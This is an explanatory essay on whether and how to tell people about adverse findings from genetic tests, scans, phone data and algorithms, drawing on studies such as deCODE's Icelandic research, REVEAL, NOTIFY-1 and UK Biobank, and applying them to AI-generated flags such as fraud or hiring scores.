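In November 2023, Stefánsson and colleagues published a study of actionable variants and lifespan in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined the genomes of 57,933 Icelanders for harmful variants in the 73 genes then on ACMG's list. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Genetic Variation and Life Span in Iceland* (2023), they reviewed 4,405 variants and judged 235 genotypes in 53 genes to be actionable. Of the people studied, 2,306 (4.0%) carried at least one of these genotypes.

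Carriers lived to a median age of 86, only a year less than everyone else, but more of them died early. A tenth of carriers died before 69, whereas a tenth of non-carriers died before 73, as Gizmodo reported. The gap was much wider for some variants, according to deCODE genetics' *1 in 25 carries a genotype that is associated with a shortened lifespan*:

| Carriers of | Years of life lost |
|---|---|
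| Any actionable genotype | 1 |
| A genotype that predisposes to cancer | 3 |
| A variant in LDLR, which causes high cholesterol | 6 |
| A harmful variant in BRCA2 | 7 |

The study compared carriers with non-carriers, and did not test whether warning carriers helped them. The seven years are the life lost to the BRCA2 variant, and a warning could save only some of them, since some people would refuse surgery and others would fall ill anyway. For other genes on the list, there may be few years to save. Of the people with an actionable variant in the heart gene MYBPC3, 10.4% had the heart muscle disease it can cause, compared with 0.8% of non-carriers. When the researchers counted all the heart conditions linked to the gene together, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. These results strongly support trying to reach BRCA2 carriers, but give weaker support for contacting all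 4%.

### The right not to know

In *The Right to Know*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2018) discuss three arguments for a right not to know. The first is that unwanted news can harm someone's interests, for instance by making them anxious. The second, based on privacy, is that people should control information about themselves. The third is that deciding for someone what they will learn violates their autonomy.

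Schaefer and Savulescu argue that each of these also supports a right to know. Ignorance can also harm someone's interests if it stops them planning for an illness. Someone who controls their own information can ask to have it, and a researcher who keeps it from them has taken over the decision. Schaefer and Savulescu conclude that researchers should tell participants anything they can be expected to understand, even if it has no medical use. Some critics reject the right not to know altogether, because they think people cannot govern their own lives without the relevant facts.

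Schaefer and Savulescu make a good case for answering people who ask, but their argument's implications are less clear for people who don't know there is anything to ask about. Íris Barkardóttir was 20 when her mother told her about the family's BRCA2 variant, and she chose not to be tested until she was 29. When a scan then showed a shadow on her breast, she briefly wished that somebody had forced the information on her. The shadow was a false alarm, and she was glad to have chosen the timing herself. Ingibergsdóttir never had that choice, so if the authorities treat silence like hers as a refusal, they are acting on a decision she never made.

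The privacy argument applies even before the question of disclosure, because it holds that researchers shouldn't analyse such information without consent. On that view, deCODE would wrong someone who never gave a sample by doing the calculation, whether or not it contacted them. Relatives' results complicate matters further. A woman may prefer not to know her own status, but if she learns that both her mother and her daughter tested positive, she can be nearly sure that she would too.

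### How to ask without giving the answer away

If a health service phones only carriers to ask whether they want to know their status, the people it calls can infer that they are carriers. The working group considered asking a larger group, to hide which members were carriers. But if the service wrote to 24,000 people, including all of perhaps 2,400 carriers, recipients who knew how it had chosen them would still learn that their chance of being a carrier was 10% instead of 0.7%.

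The group suggested writing to people with a family history of breast cancer, who already know their risk may be raised. But over half of the carriers who later answered the hospital's questions had no family history of cancer, or knew of none. The group also thought these letters would break the same law as contacting the carriers directly.

Offering results to everyone does not reveal who has a finding. Viking Genes, a Scottish study of people with grandparents from Orkney and Shetland, did not offer results when it recruited its volunteers, but wrote to them in 2023 asking whether they wanted any actionable findings. *Actionable genetic variants in 4,198 Scottish participants from the Orkney and Shetland founder populations* reports that 104 people had such a finding, and that the team notified 64 who had consented, or their next of kin. This is a decent result, although the people contacted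 had already joined a study.

The Icelandic group preferred a portal within the health service, where people could log in and ask for their status. On the day the group gave its opinion in May 2018, deCODE opened its own portal. Users identified themselves electronically, gave their consent and waited a few weeks for a text message. About 20,000 people signed up in the first 24 hours. After a year, over 46,000 had signed up, or 19% of adults of Icelandic origin, fewer than the 200,000 Stefánsson had hoped for.

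About 17,000 of those who registered had no usable sample, and some 5,000 of them gave one. Around 34,000 people were told their results were ready, and 352 of them were carriers. Those 352 were about one in seven of the country's carriers, counting children, and at least 40 of them already knew. By then 195 had contacted the hospital's genetic counsellors, and every confirmatory test agreed with deCODE's result. This is reassuring about the portal, but it does not test the inferences about people who never gave a sample, because deCODE asked anyone without a sample to provide one.

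The portal attracted people the clinic rarely saw. Men made up 41% of those who came for counselling because of it, compared with less than 30% before. But staff at the breast screening unit thought women who had used the portal were more upset than those who had come through ordinary counselling, perhaps because nobody had prepared them for the result. Counsellors recorded the first reactions of 85 people, and 26 of those reactions were positive. One person said the result was "like a death sentence", but many said later that they were grateful.

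Direct contact probably reaches more people. In an American trial, relatives of BRCA carriers were more likely to get tested if a trained navigator contacted them and sent a saliva kit than if the carrier passed on a letter (Le 2026, *Navigator Outreach Helped More Relatives of BRCA Carriers Get Tested*). The navigator tells a carrier's brother or sister that the variant is in the family, which means they have roughly a 50% chance of having it. They can still decline the test and not find out, but a carrier whom deCODE phoned with a result would not have that choice.

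### Plans for an opt-out

The Icelandic government issued a regulation on notifying research participants in 2019 and repealed it the following January (Heilbrigðisráðuneytið, *Reglugerð um brottfall reglugerðar um tilkynningar til þátttakenda í vísindarannsóknum á heilbrigðissviði*, 2020). The health minister has since drafted a plan to tell participants about important new findings unless they have opted out (Heilbrigðisráðherra, *Tillaga til þingsályktunar um einstaklingssniðna heilbrigðisþjónustu*, 2026). Telling them about findings that already exist would still require their consent, which they could give through a portal.

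The minister's draft says that marginalised people and those outside the capital region are probably less likely to take part in research or to seek out information about themselves. A portal would presumably miss many of the same people. The draft also says that researchers cannot contact a carrier's relatives, so someone with inherited high cholesterol may get treatment in time only if a relative thinks to call. It suggests that the health service could use genealogies to find people at risk and invite them for screening. This seems the most promising approach for people who never gave a sample, because an invitation reaches those who don't suspect they are at risk and still lets them refuse.

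In April 2026 the health ministry also drafted a regulation, *Reglugerð um tilkynningar til þátttakenda í vísindarannsókn á heilbrigðissviði* (2026), that would make researchers ask people when they enrol whether they want to hear about serious, treatable risks. It would apply only to people who actively take part in research. Nobody would ask a woman who has never enrolled in or consented to anything, even if deCODE could infer from samples given by her son and his father that she almost certainly has a variant that takes seven years off the typical carrier's life.

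## Alzheimer's risk: a trial of whether telling people harms them

Researchers who withhold genetic findings often do so for fear of distressing people. The best-known test of that fear is the REVEAL study, in which American researchers told healthy adults whether they carried a gene variant that makes Alzheimer's disease more likely. This is a hard case for disclosure because the disease is frightening and the researchers could offer nothing to prevent it.

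The gene, APOE, has three common versions, and everyone inherits one copy of the gene from each parent. One copy of the ε4 version roughly triples the risk of Alzheimer's, and two copies raise it much further, although many carriers never develop the disease. Experts advised against testing healthy people for ε4, largely because they worried about the emotional effects.

### How REVEAL worked

*Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial that ran from 2000 to 2003 in Boston, Cleveland and New York. Every participant had a parent with Alzheimer's. The researchers interviewed 301 people by phone, and 218 of them came to a 90-minute group session, where a genetic counsellor explained that the test had limits and offered no medical benefit. Of these, 183 then met the counsellor alone and gave blood. Twelve later dropped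 out, and the researchers excluded seven people who did poorly on tests of thinking and two with high depression scores.

That left 162 people. The researchers randomly assigned 111 of them to learn their genetic result and 51 not to. Everyone saw charts of how often the children of Alzheimer's patients develop the disease at each age. The 111 also saw a line for their own genotype and took home a written estimate of their risk up to age 85. The comparison group also heard some unwelcome news, so the trial measured the effect of adding the genetic result.

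Participants filled in questionnaires six weeks, six months and a year later. One measured anxiety on a scale from 0 to 63, where 16 counts as moderate. Another measured depression from 0 to 60, where concern starts at 16 to 20. A third measured distress about the test from 0 to 75, where 20 or more may be serious. The researchers treated a difference of five points on any of these as large enough to matter to a patient.

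### What happened to the people who learned their result

Over the year, the people who learned their result averaged 4.5 for anxiety, compared with 4.4 for those who did not. For depression the averages were 8.8 and 8.7, and for distress about the test they were 6.9 and 7.5. None of these differences was statistically significant. Of the 111, 53 had learned that they carried ε4:

| Average score | Not told (51) | Told: carriers (53) | Told: non-carriers (58) |
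|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, 6 weeks | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Anxiety, 1 year | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Depression, 6 weeks | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Depression, 1 year | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Distress about the test, 6 weeks | 6.7 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Distress about the test, 1 year | 7.7 | 8.5 | 5.1 |

At six weeks, the carriers were somewhat more distressed about the test than the people who weren't told their results, and the trial was too small to rule out a five-point difference. By the end of the year the gap was less than a point. The non-carriers were clearly less distressed than the carriers, so learning that they were not carriers seems to have helped them.

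Carriers were more likely than the other participants to say that learning their genotype had affected them badly overall, but no less likely than non-carriers to say they would take the test again. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, a 2016 review, describes later interviews in which 4 of 17 carriers said they were relieved because they had expected their risk to be higher. Others called their results "frightening" or "depressing". The review also covers a separate study that simply asked people how they felt after learning their APOE result. After a month, 8 of 27 carriers said they felt depressed, and 4 still did at ten months. No non-carriers said so at either point. The standard questionnaires may not be sensitive enough to detect this kind of distress.

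REVEAL's comparison group was also unusual, because its members had wanted their result enough to go through counselling and give blood, and then were not told it. Eight of the 51 left the trial, compared with 6 of the 111 who were told, and some were unhappy about not being told. If the refusal upset people, the comparison would make disclosure look less harmful than it is. But refusal would upset people outside a trial too, so this is partly a reason to tell people who ask.

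The trial provides little evidence about rare but serious reactions. Thirteen people scored badly enough to trigger a safety check: 3 of the 51 who did not learn their result, 4 of the 58 non-carriers and 6 of the 53 carriers. Two of those six had two copies of ε4, out of only three such people in the trial who learned their result. All 13 blamed other things, such as illness in the family or stress at work. They may well have been right, but the numbers are too small to tell. Even if 1 in 100 carriers had a breakdown after hearing the news, there would be a 59% chance (0.99 to the power of 53) that none of REVEAL's 53 carriers did. Green and colleagues wanted larger and longer studies to look for delayed reactions and unwise life decisions.

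People who were anxious or depressed beforehand tended to score worse afterwards, and REVEAL had left out the most anxious and depressed people. Later REVEAL trials tried shorter counselling and disclosure by phone, but excluded similar people, as *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information* explains. REVEAL is therefore good evidence that most stable, well-prepared people who want this news can cope with it, but much weaker evidence about everyone else.

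### Worse memory after bad news

A finding can also harm someone without upsetting them. *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance* (Lineweaver, Bondi and colleagues, 2014) compared 144 healthy adults in San Diego aged 52 to 89. Of the 50 who carried ε4, half had learned this from a counsellor, on average about eight months earlier, and the other half did not know. Of the 94 non-carriers, 49 knew their result.

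An examiner, who did not know anyone's genotype or who had been told, read out two short stories and counted how many of their 50 ideas each person could recall:

| Ideas recalled | Did not know their result | Knew their result |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers, immediately | 31.9 | 22.9 |
| Carriers, after 30 minutes | 28.1 | 17.7 |
| Non-carriers, immediately | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| Non-carriers, after 30 minutes | 24.3 | 20.6 |

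Carriers who knew their status remembered far less than carriers who didn't know. They also rated their own memory lower on one of seven scales, while non-carriers who knew their status rated theirs higher on three. Lineweaver and colleagues suggest that people who expect to forget may try less hard or give up sooner. The groups did not differ in depression, so a study that measured only mood would have missed the effect.

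This result calls for caution because nobody assigned people at random to learn their genotype. Most of those who knew had joined a study that offered the result, while most of the others had never been offered it. The non-carriers who knew their result also recalled slightly less than those who did not, and good news probably didn't cause that. The difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the people who knew had somewhat worse memories to begin with. Subtracting this difference from the carriers' gap would leave about six ideas instead of nine. The team also forgot to give 30 people the story test, which left only 23 carriers in each group. And the carriers who knew their result did no worse than those who did not on a second test, in which they redrew a complicated figure from memory.

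If the effect is real, it could be serious, because doctors use tests like these to diagnose dementia. A healthy carrier might do badly because she knows her risk, and be wrongly diagnosed. Something similar could happen to an employee who learns that software rates her as a poor performer. If she loses confidence and her work gets worse, the rating will seem to have been right. This is a guess, but it is worth testing before anyone sends out bare scores on a large scale.

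### Newer and larger studies

Since REVEAL, researchers have asked many more people how they felt about their genetic results. *The Psychosocial Impact of Receiving Whole Genome and Whole Exome Sequencing Results* (Albu, Ciucă and Moldovan, 2026) reviews 45 studies of adults, 36 of them American. The studies had 7,680 participants in total, some of them counted more than once.

The results broadly agree with REVEAL. Eighteen studies measured distress about the test, and it was generally low. Anxiety scores tended to rise after disclosure, typically at six weeks or six months, and then fall. Few people regretted being tested. People who had counselling were less distressed, but this difference faded within three to six months. But learning of a variant linked to a rare disease could cause intense worry, and younger women who unexpectedly learned of a BRCA variant struggled to understand their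 risk and decide what to do.

These averages probably understate how hard bad news is to receive, because many of the participants received none. The largest study in the review covered 1,442 people who got a letter saying that the laboratory had found nothing. Albu and colleagues also point out that most participants were white, well educated and fairly well off, and that healthy people may volunteer for sequencing only if they expect to cope with the result.

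Counselling seems to help, so it matters whether people manage without it. *A randomized study of digital versus genetic counselor return* (Godbole, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes the RESPECT3 trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which compares a genetic counsellor with a website. The team first writes to biobank participants, some with a serious finding and some without, and lets them opt out, so getting the letter doesn't reveal whether someone has a finding. At least four weeks later, the people with a finding who haven't opted out get a second letter. Half can then hear the result from a counsellor by phone or video, and half can read it on a private web page.

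The team plans to have 255 people in each group. They will accept the website as good enough if, within a week of disclosure, its users are at most about 1.9 points more distressed than the other group and score at most about 1.3 points lower on a 16-question test of what they understood. In a pilot study, website users were about as distressed as the others (6.0 against 6.2) and understood slightly less (12.5 against 13.2). The full trial was still running when Godbole and colleagues published its design in March 2026.

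Even in RESPECT3, website users can ask for a counsellor at any time. Some ordinary patients get less help. *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release* covers American patients who had tests for inherited cancer risk. Among those with a harmful variant, 6 of the 12 who saw the result as soon as it was released felt a good or great deal of anxiety, compared with 3 of the 14 who heard it through a clinician. The difference could easily be chance, but it is in the expected direction. In *The psychosocial impact of receiving a polygenic risk score*, men with a high risk of prostate cancer said it had helped to know that a nurse would call within a few days.

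The eMERGE network has disclosed risks on a much larger scale. *Return of genome-informed risk-assessment results for common conditions to 23,840 adults* (2026) describes how the network gave people aged 3 to 75 at ten sites reports on their risk of 11 common conditions, which combined polygenic scores, single-gene variants and family history. About 35% (8,305 people) were at high risk of at least one condition. Staff tried to speak individually to 4,911 people with the more serious kinds of result, and sent the remaining reports by post, email or patient portal. The conversations took place for 78.5% of the adults and 67.5% of the children, and most of the others couldn't be reached. Education, home ownership and health insurance were strongly associated with whether the conversation took place.

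These figures show that a large programme can deliver bad news to most of the people who need it in one-to-one conversations, by phone, by video or face to face, but they don't measure how those people felt. Participants had to agree in advance to accept a report and to name a clinician who would receive it, according to Mount Sinai's *The Electronic Medical Records and GEnomics (eMERGE) Network Genomic Risk Assessment*. An organisation that wrote to people who had not agreed to this would probably reach fewer of them, and those it reached would be less prepared.

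### Harms other than distress

Researchers have measured distress more than any other harm, but it may not be the most important one. A finding can also change what people do. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* notes that people who learned they carried ε4 were more likely to plan to buy long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help with daily life. That may be a sensible precaution, but it would be an expensive mistake if the result were wrong or the person had misunderstood it.

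Patients can also have tests and treatment they don't need. *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* criticises eMERGE for telling people that they are at "high" or "average" risk of most conditions without saying how high. For prostate cancer, the network puts the top 10% of men in the high-risk group. By the paper's estimate, this group includes 26% of the men who will get the disease and 10% of those who won't. If 50 men in every 1,000 will develop prostate cancer, the high-risk group would contain 13 of them and 95 men who won't develop it. Some of the 95 might have unnecessary biopsies, while the 37 others who will get cancer would be told their risk was average and might worry less than they should.

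The next harm is losing insurance or work. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) forbids health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums. It also forbids employers with 15 or more staff from using it in hiring, firing or promotion. Genetic information includes relatives' test results and family medical history. GINA doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, though some states have stricter laws. It also doesn't protect people from discrimination over a disease they already have, so they must rely on other laws for that.

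The gap for long-term care insurance is particularly awkward for ε4 carriers, because they are more likely to want this insurance. In many states the insurer can ask about genetic tests, and someone who knows her result must then reveal it or lie. Someone who was never tested has nothing to declare, so not knowing a genetic result can protect people from discrimination. The eMERGE network also puts its reports into participants' health records, which an insurer may ask to see.

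Not knowing about a bad hiring score or a fraud flag gives a person no such protection, because the organisation most likely to use it against her already has it. GINA is also unlikely to help her, because it covers genes and family history, not other inferences software might make about her health or character.

Another harm is what psychologists call "inflicted insight", painful self-knowledge that researchers force on participants who never asked for it. The usual example is Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which volunteers learned that they would obey an order to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Such knowledge is especially hard to bear when people can do nothing with it, which is why geneticists prefer to return results that people can act on.

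REVEAL's carriers could not do much with their result either, but they knew this in advance and had asked for the result. Even people who agree to a test can be unsure what to do with what they learn. In *A mixed-methods exploration of stakeholder experiences and perspectives*, a Swedish study of polygenic scores for breast cancer, 85% of 400 participants felt calm about their result and 15% were worried, but a recurring complaint was "What am I expected to do with my result?"

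A rejected applicant who learns only her score is in a worse position, since she never asked for it. If the employer also tells her that the software missed three years of her work history, and lets her correct the error, the same bad news becomes useful. More information would make the disclosure less painful, but an anxious employer might be tempted to send less. Telling people about some police findings can put them in physical danger, however kindly the letter is worded.

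### A trial for adverse AI findings

REVEAL doesn't show that people would cope equally well with an accusation from a benefits agency. Nearly everyone in these studies had chosen to take part, and many had a counsellor. They also heard the news from people who wanted to help them and had no power to punish them. A claimant flagged for fraud usually hasn't agreed to be investigated, has nobody to explain the finding, and may be about to lose her income. She could easily be more distressed than any of REVEAL's carriers. But losing her income would probably upset her more than learning about the flag, and she would lose it whether or not the agency told her.

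No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to be told, or not told, about a real adverse finding by an AI system. The Alzheimer's research suggests that asking people to imagine such a finding is not a reliable way to learn how they would react to a real one. In *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk*, published in 2024, healthy adults who imagined receiving an APOE result expected to feel some worry and sadness even if their risk turned out to be low. In REVEAL, people who actually received good news were, if anything, less distressed than those who were not told their results.

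A proper trial would be feasible. An agency that currently tells claimants nothing could phase in a notice, choosing at random which flagged claimants receive it first. If the law already requires a notice, the agency could vary how much the notice explains. Either way, the trial should include everyone the system flags, since those who volunteer are likely to be the most confident. It could use questionnaires like REVEAL's for distress, but it would also need to measure:

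- whether people understood the finding, and whether they challenged it;
- how many wrong findings the agency corrected, and how long that took;
- how much time and money people spent on challenging it;
- whether they kept the benefit or job, or gave up something they were entitled to;
- whether guilty people used the warning to hide evidence.

The second of these is probably the most important, and genetic studies of distress have no real equivalent. To measure it, someone independent would have to establish which findings were wrong, ideally without knowing who had received a notice, as with the examiner in San Diego. Suppose that 5% of wrongly flagged people get the finding corrected without a notice, and 10% do with one. A trial would need about 435 wrongly flagged people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is several times the size of REVEAL, but a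 national benefits agency could find that many people fairly quickly if its system makes mistakes at close to the rate expected when fraud is rare.

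## Old scans and phone data: medical findings made by algorithms

Researchers have run randomised trials of telling patients what an algorithm found about them, though doctors could use those findings to help the patients. The best-known trial, NOTIFY-1, used chest scans already on file at a hospital. A lung scan also shows the heart, and sometimes calcium in its arteries. This calcium is a sign of artery disease and is strongly linked to heart attacks and strokes, as the American Heart Association's *Opportunistic Detection of Coronary Artery Calcium on Non-Cardiac Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) explains. Statins, which lower cholesterol, reduce the risk. But doctors had ordered the scans for other reasons, so patients often never heard about the calcium.

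### Calcium on old chest scans

In NOTIFY-1, published in 2023, Alexander Sandhu and colleagues at Stanford University ran an algorithm on scans taken from 2014 to 2019 of 2,113 patients with no known artery disease and no previous statin prescription. The algorithm marked calcium in 424 of them. The team excluded more than half of these patients after reading their medical records, and a radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) checked the remaining 194. The radiologist confirmed the calcium in 173 but did not confirm it in the other 21, about one in nine of those checked.

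The researchers randomly assigned 86 of the 173 patients to notification and gave the other 87 usual care. Each notified patient and their family doctor received a picture of the calcium in the patient's arteries, with the official advice on statins. Within six months, 44 of the 86 notified patients (51%) had a statin prescription, compared with 6 of the other 87 (7%). More of the notified patients also had heart tests (13, compared with 2).

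Behaviour changed far more than in most of the genetic studies, probably because the next step was so easy. Statins are cheap, and the letter went to somebody who could prescribe them. But the trial can't separate the effect of telling the patient from the effect of telling the doctor.

Later trials have not settled this either. Stanford's second trial enrolled 202 patients and, for those randomly assigned to notification, messaged the doctor and the patient at the same time, according to BiotechHunter's *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial*. Another Stanford trial enrolled 233 patients who already had artery disease but were not taking cholesterol-lowering drugs, and it also notified both doctor and patient in the notification group. Tundra Space's *AI Detection of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium to Enhance Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* describes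 the largest trial, AI INFORM, which plans to include 1,500 patients at several hospitals and gives the information to clinicians. In July 2026, Huck and Blair reported in *AI Detection of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium to Enhance Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* that informing clinicians substantially increased treatment at one hospital. Nanox.AI, which makes the software, helped to fund the study.

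If telling the doctor is enough to get people treated, the health benefit alone may not justify a letter to the patient. But a letter could let the patient follow up with a doctor who ignored the message, and patients might reasonably expect to be told about their own heart. A trial comparing telling the doctor with telling both would show how much the patient's letter adds.

It is also unclear how much the extra prescriptions help. *Coronary artery calcium score*, a review of the field, reports that by early 2026 nobody had published a randomised trial showing that acting on this kind of calcium prevents heart attacks or deaths. According to the review, Stanford's second trial is expected to compare heart attacks and similar events over ten years, but the trial has only 202 participants, which is very few for this comparison. If 10 in every 100 patients would otherwise have a heart attack,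 and notification prevented a quarter of these, the two groups would differ by two or three people.

The CorCal Outcomes trial gives some reason for caution about treating a rise in prescriptions as evidence of benefit. It compared two ways of choosing who should start a statin, one based on a calcium measurement and the other on traditional risk factors such as cholesterol. AlphaGalileo's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium* (2026) reports no difference in major cardiovascular events between the two. Participants had fewer events than the researchers expected, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. It also didn't test telling people about something on an old scan.

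Learning about their heart risk doesn't seem to frighten people much. In ROBINSCA, researchers randomly assigned 43,447 people to a dedicated heart scan or a traditional risk assessment, and the scans caused no clinically relevant anxiety. But those people had been invited to a heart check, and a letter about a scan from years ago would surprise people more.

### When radiologists look at every scan

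UK Biobank does not tell volunteers about genetic findings, but it does tell them about some findings from its scans. It set out to scan the brains, hearts, bodies and bones of 100,000 volunteers. According to *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants*, nobody routinely checks the images for disease. But if the radiographer operating the scanner happens to notice something that could seriously threaten the volunteer's life, bodily functions or quality of life, a radiologist reviews it. If the radiologist agrees, UK Biobank writes to the volunteer and their family doctor. Volunteers agree to this when they join the imaging study, and they can't opt out of the letters.

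*Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) compared this rule with a more thorough one. For the first 1,000 people scanned, in 2014, radiographers flagged whatever they happened to notice, and radiologists reviewed every image without knowing what the radiographers had flagged. UK Biobank wrote to everyone in whom a radiologist saw something potentially serious, and the researchers followed them for about six months to learn the final diagnosis.

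| | Radiographer flags, radiologist confirms | Radiologist reviews every scan |
|---|---|---|
| People with a potentially serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Final diagnosis serious | 5 | 21 |
| Final diagnosis not serious, or still uncertain | 13 | 158 |
| Share that proved serious | 28% | 12% |

The radiographers had flagged 66 people, and the radiologists dismissed 48 of those flags. Reviewing every scan revealed 16 more serious conditions, including three lung tumours. It also meant that 145 more people received a worrying letter but turned out to have nothing serious, which is about nine false alarms for each extra serious diagnosis.

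Some of the false alarms did harm. Twelve people whose condition turned out not to be serious had an invasive procedure or operation, compared with 11 of those whose condition was serious. Of the 124 people who answered questions about the effects on their lives, 21 reported an effect on their own or their family's emotional wellbeing and 11 reported an effect on their insurance or finances. Correct findings could also be hard to live with, and one volunteer with a serious diagnosis felt "mugged by medical technology".

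Of 145 people whom UK Biobank had told about a medical finding, 142 were glad to know, but their doctors judged that 35 of 86 patients were worse off overall. The volunteers' gratitude is a poor guide to policy, because someone who gets a frightening letter and then an all-clear may well feel grateful for both. Only 55 of 149 thought that researchers should always tell people about such findings. When the researchers asked 105 of them twice, a few months apart, 36 changed their answer.

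Gibson and colleagues, several of whom worked for UK Biobank, conclude that the existing rule is better for this study. They argue that a missed disease leaves a volunteer no worse off than before, whereas a false alarm can do harm and uses public health services, and that the benefit of finding these diseases early is uncertain. This is a reasonable defence of a research project that never promised a health check. It is less convincing for a volunteer who assumes that hearing nothing from UK Biobank means they are healthy. People do misunderstand what they have agreed to, and about a quarter of those surveyed wrongly believed that they could choose whether to hear about a serious finding.

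UK Biobank objected to reviewing every scan because of the false alarms, and it did not count cost-effectiveness when it chose its rule. By the study's figures, reviewing everything would produce 15,800 false alarms in 100,000 people, compared with 1,300 under the existing rule. Software could read all those scans cheaply and without occupying a radiologist, but if it were only as accurate as the radiologists, it would produce just as many false alarms.

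A more selective search could do better. If the radiologists had reviewed only brain and heart scans, UK Biobank could have sent roughly half as many letters, while missing four of the 21 serious conditions. About one in five findings on those scans proved serious, compared with only 3 of 68 on body scans, which were mostly of the abdomen.

Mistakes were easier to clear up in NOTIFY-1 than in UK Biobank. In NOTIFY-1, a radiologist could check the algorithm by looking at the same scan again before anyone wrote to the patient. In UK Biobank, a radiologist had already confirmed the findings, so the only way to learn more was to send the volunteer for further tests. A finding that someone can verify without involving the patient is much safer to disclose. Hospitals should probably keep that check even as the software improves. Ron Blankstein, one of AI INFORM's investigators, told Diagnostic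 Imaging (2026) that someone still has to make sure the algorithm traced the calcium correctly, although in most cases it agreed closely with human readers.

### Inferring illness from a phone

A scan or a genome gives researchers a limited set of findings, usually on one occasion, while a phone can supply new ones every hour. Psychiatrists define many disorders partly by how people behave, but they rarely see patients outside the clinic. Some researchers therefore use digital phenotyping, which means collecting data from phones, watches and other devices to assess or predict a person's mental state.

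*Returning Individual Research Results from Digital Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Shen, Baum and colleagues, 2023), by an expert group supported by the US National Institute of Mental Health, sets out what researchers should do with participants' results. It begins with a hypothetical study of young adults whose devices record their location, sleep, heart rate, messages and web searches. The research team wants to know when symptoms of severe mental illness rise or fall, but it would probably also learn which participants were thinking about suicide, using illegal drugs or driving drunk.

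A genetic laboratory can consult a list of 84 genes to decide what to report. Most kinds of phone data have no agreed standards for accurate measurement, let alone a list of findings worth returning. *Transforming Digital Phenotyping Raw Data Into Actionable Biomarkers* points out that researchers have repeated very few phone-data studies, partly because teams process the data differently.

The software might infer that a participant has used heroin because she stopped at a cash machine, went to a place known for drug sales and exchanged certain texts, and then her heart rate and blood pressure changed suddenly. The measurements could be wrong, for example if riding a bicycle jolted the blood pressure sensor. Shen and colleagues call this a question of analytical validity. There is also a question of clinical validity, because the pattern may not reliably indicate heroin use even if every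 measurement is right. For example, she may have gone there to visit a friend.

Errors accumulate when measurement is constant. A laboratory usually tests someone for a variant once, but an app might check for signs of relapse every day. If it gave a false alarm on 1% of healthy days, and the errors were independent, 97% of healthy participants would get at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.99^365), and the average would be between three and four. People who receive too many alerts may learn to ignore them, including the correct ones.

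### What to return, when, and by whom

Shen and colleagues don't offer a list of valid findings. They ask researchers to rate the benefit and risk of returning each kind of result, and they suggest a starting point for three of the nine combinations. The examples below are theirs:

| Benefit to participant | Low risk | Unknown risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Offer it (step counts) | No default (sleep data for someone with bipolar disorder) | No default (signs of an approaching psychotic break) |
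| Unknown | No default | No default (pauses in breathing that may be a device fault) | Do not return it |
| Low | No default (amount of data a phone uses each month) | No default | Do not return it (an unproven warning of degenerative brain disease) |

Whether a measurement is safe to show someone can depend on the person. Most people can safely see how long they slept, but for someone with bipolar disorder, a bad night may be an early sign of mania, and a report of it could worry them.

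The grid sets no default for six of its boxes, so it is more useful for organising an argument than for settling one. A team that is unsure about a suicide warning will find it in one of those boxes. But the researchers must at least explain their choice to an ethics board before the study starts, tell participants about it when asking for consent, and review it every year. Shen and colleagues think participants should have the option to receive low-risk, useful results. They would also let researchers return some results from software trained on people unlike the participants, if the benefit is high and the researchers explain the possible bias. A strict ban on such results would leave participants in more diverse studies with fewer results.

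The hardest choice is when to tell people. Genetic researchers can spend months confirming a result before telling anyone, because the variant will still be there. A warning that someone is about to harm themselves is useful only if it arrives in time. Shen and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide in advance what level of risk triggers a message, and to tell participants and their doctors. Less urgent results, such as sleep reports, can go out daily or at longer intervals.

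Researchers review some of the data months or years after collecting it, so they may not see a sign of suicidal thinking in time to act. An app that promises real-time warnings leads people to expect that somebody is watching, and researchers who can't monitor the data that closely should say so plainly at the start.

It is also unclear who should explain the findings to participants. Genetic counsellors have their own training and professional bodies, but nobody specialises in explaining inferences about someone's mind drawn from phone data. Shen and colleagues suggest that professionals who work with young people should help return results in a study like the hypothetical one they describe. An automatic message is faster and cheaper, but it may reach the participant anywhere, including places where a classmate could read it.

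Under American health privacy rules, participants at many research sites have the right to request their results, even if the researchers think the results are too uncertain to share. Researchers can suspend this right during a clinical study only if participants agreed to that when they joined. Otherwise, researchers can attach a warning about the results' reliability, but they can't discourage participants from asking.

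### When telling people changes the finding

Some findings can stop being true once people learn of them. Someone told that they have been sleeping badly may start going to bed earlier, whereas a BRCA2 variant remains after it is disclosed. Prompting such a change is often the reason for telling people, but it makes the software harder to evaluate. Suppose an app warns 100 people that they may relapse into drug use, and 40 of them would have relapsed without the warning. If the warning prevents half of those relapses, only 20 people relapse, and the app appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. A warning that demoralised people could cause more relapses and make the app look more accurate than it was.

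Researchers can deal with this by randomly varying who receives results and when. Shen and colleagues recommend studying disclosure as a treatment, which might mean that some participants receive no results. Withholding sleep reports is easy to defend, but withholding warnings of suicide risk would be much harder to justify unless the researchers did not know whether the warnings helped.

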